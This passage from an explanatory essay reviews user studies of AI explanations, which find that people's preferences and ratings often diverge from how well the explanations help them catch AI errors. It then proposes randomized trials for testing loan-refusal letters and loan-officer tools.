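*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) is closer to the loan case. It considers which of two pieces of feedback is more useful to a woman whose bank has refused her a loan. In one example, both say that she would have been refused even a much smaller loan, and one adds that this is because she is 57. People may well prefer the fuller version, but that doesn't show what she could do with the extra information.

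Researchers who measure both preference and performance can find that people do worse with the explanations they prefer. In *Graphionale* (August 2026), Wang, Ma and colleagues first asked ten people how they would like to see a language model's reasoning. The participants disliked long blocks of text and suggested short labels, colours and details that open on request. The researchers then built diagrams to match and compared them with text containing the same reasoning.

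In the main experiment, 204 people each answered 15 questions, saw the AI's reasoning, and could then change their answer. The reasoning was wrong for five questions. Some people got logic puzzles in words and others got visual patterns, with either diagrams or text.

- On the word puzzles, people with diagrams corrected the AI's errors 12.7 percentage points more often than people with text. They were also less satisfied, by 0.76 points on the rating scale.
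- On the visual patterns, people with diagrams corrected errors 23.3 percentage points less often, and they rejected good reasoning more often. They were more satisfied, by 0.74 points, and found the explanations more helpful.

Both times, people did better with the format they liked less. Wang and colleagues think the diagrams made faulty logic easier to trace but drew people's attention away from the pictures they needed to check. The experiment shows that a design can follow users' wishes closely, earn good ratings and still make their decisions worse. It used puzzles and one style of diagram, so it doesn't show that people usually prefer the worse explanation.

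Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested written explanations in May. They gave 125 people, in five groups of 25, eight hard science and maths problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants had finished secondary school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each group saw something different alongside the answers. The table's acceptance rate for wrong answers is calculated from the published precision and recall.

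| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, one-sided explanations and full reasoning both made people more willing to accept right answers, by about 15 percentage points, and wrong ones by much less, so overall judgments improved a little. The paper concludes that both are "persuasive but not informative", which is a stronger conclusion than its numbers support. Only the arguments for and against clearly reduced the acceptance of wrong answers, which fits Miller's case for showing people evidence on both sides. However, the groups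 were small, and the best and worst overall results differed by only about 13 judgments out of 200.

People in that study rated the model's reasoning and its summary least helpful for understanding how it had reached its answer, yet those who saw the full reasoning tied for the best overall result. A team that dropped whatever users rated lowest would have dropped one of the two best options.

Baer and colleagues found a similar gap in March. In the groups whose highlighting was 70% and 55% correct, people predicted the AI's decisions barely better than chance, but 40% and 37% of them agreed that they understood how it worked. Ratings correlated with performance only when the explanations were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately. That makes satisfaction surveys least useful when a lender would most need them, which is when a letter is wrong.

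People's actions can also differ from what they say about trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates trust from reliance, the choice to act on an AI's output. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that breaks a language model's answers about research papers into claims and evidence. The 26 participants reported trusting the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but they didn't rely on it significantly less.

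A 2021 study by Bansal and others found the same pattern. Explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI whether or not it was right. That study predates today's language models, but the newer experiments show that more fluent explanations haven't removed the problem.

### Explanations that did help

There is some evidence that explanations work. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, found in October that people gained more from the AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This result compares experiments that also differed in other ways, so the explanations may not have caused all of the extra gain.

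Individual studies have also found that explanations improved people's performance. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whom to trust, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), people performed significantly better at a business task after seeing counterfactual explanations.

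These results and the less encouraging ones suggest that the effect depends heavily on the task, the format and whether the AI is right. A lender therefore can't adopt the pass mark from another study, or assume that its own explanations would pass because the ones in that study did.

### Putting wishes and outputs through the same trial

A needs-first team might have interviews in which applicants ask for a short, friendly letter with one main reason, and an outputs-first team might have a language model's letter that everybody admired. Both teams have evidence of what people like, but this doesn't show that either requirement is right, because the ten people who helped design the diagrams also knew what they liked.

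The lender can settle the matter by testing both letters in one randomized trial, with a bare refusal as the control. Besides answering the four questions, participants could receive a file in which the lender has recorded two years in the job instead of 12, and the lender could count how many notice the error. The friendly letter with one reason would probably do badly on this test, since it might not mention the years at all.

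The trial for loan officers needs cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. If the pass mark counted only how many of the model's mistakes officers caught, an explanation that made them distrust everything could pass. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists measures researchers already use for both kinds of case, including over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong) and under-reliance (ignoring it when it is right).

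The results should still include people's preferences. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) had 41 people work through 34 imagined credit refusals to find out how large a change each person would accept. Only applicants can supply that information. Preferences also matter because people may stop reading a letter they dislike, however accurate it is. If the more useful letter gets worse ratings, the lender should rewrite it and repeat the trial, but high ratings shouldn't make up for wrong answers.
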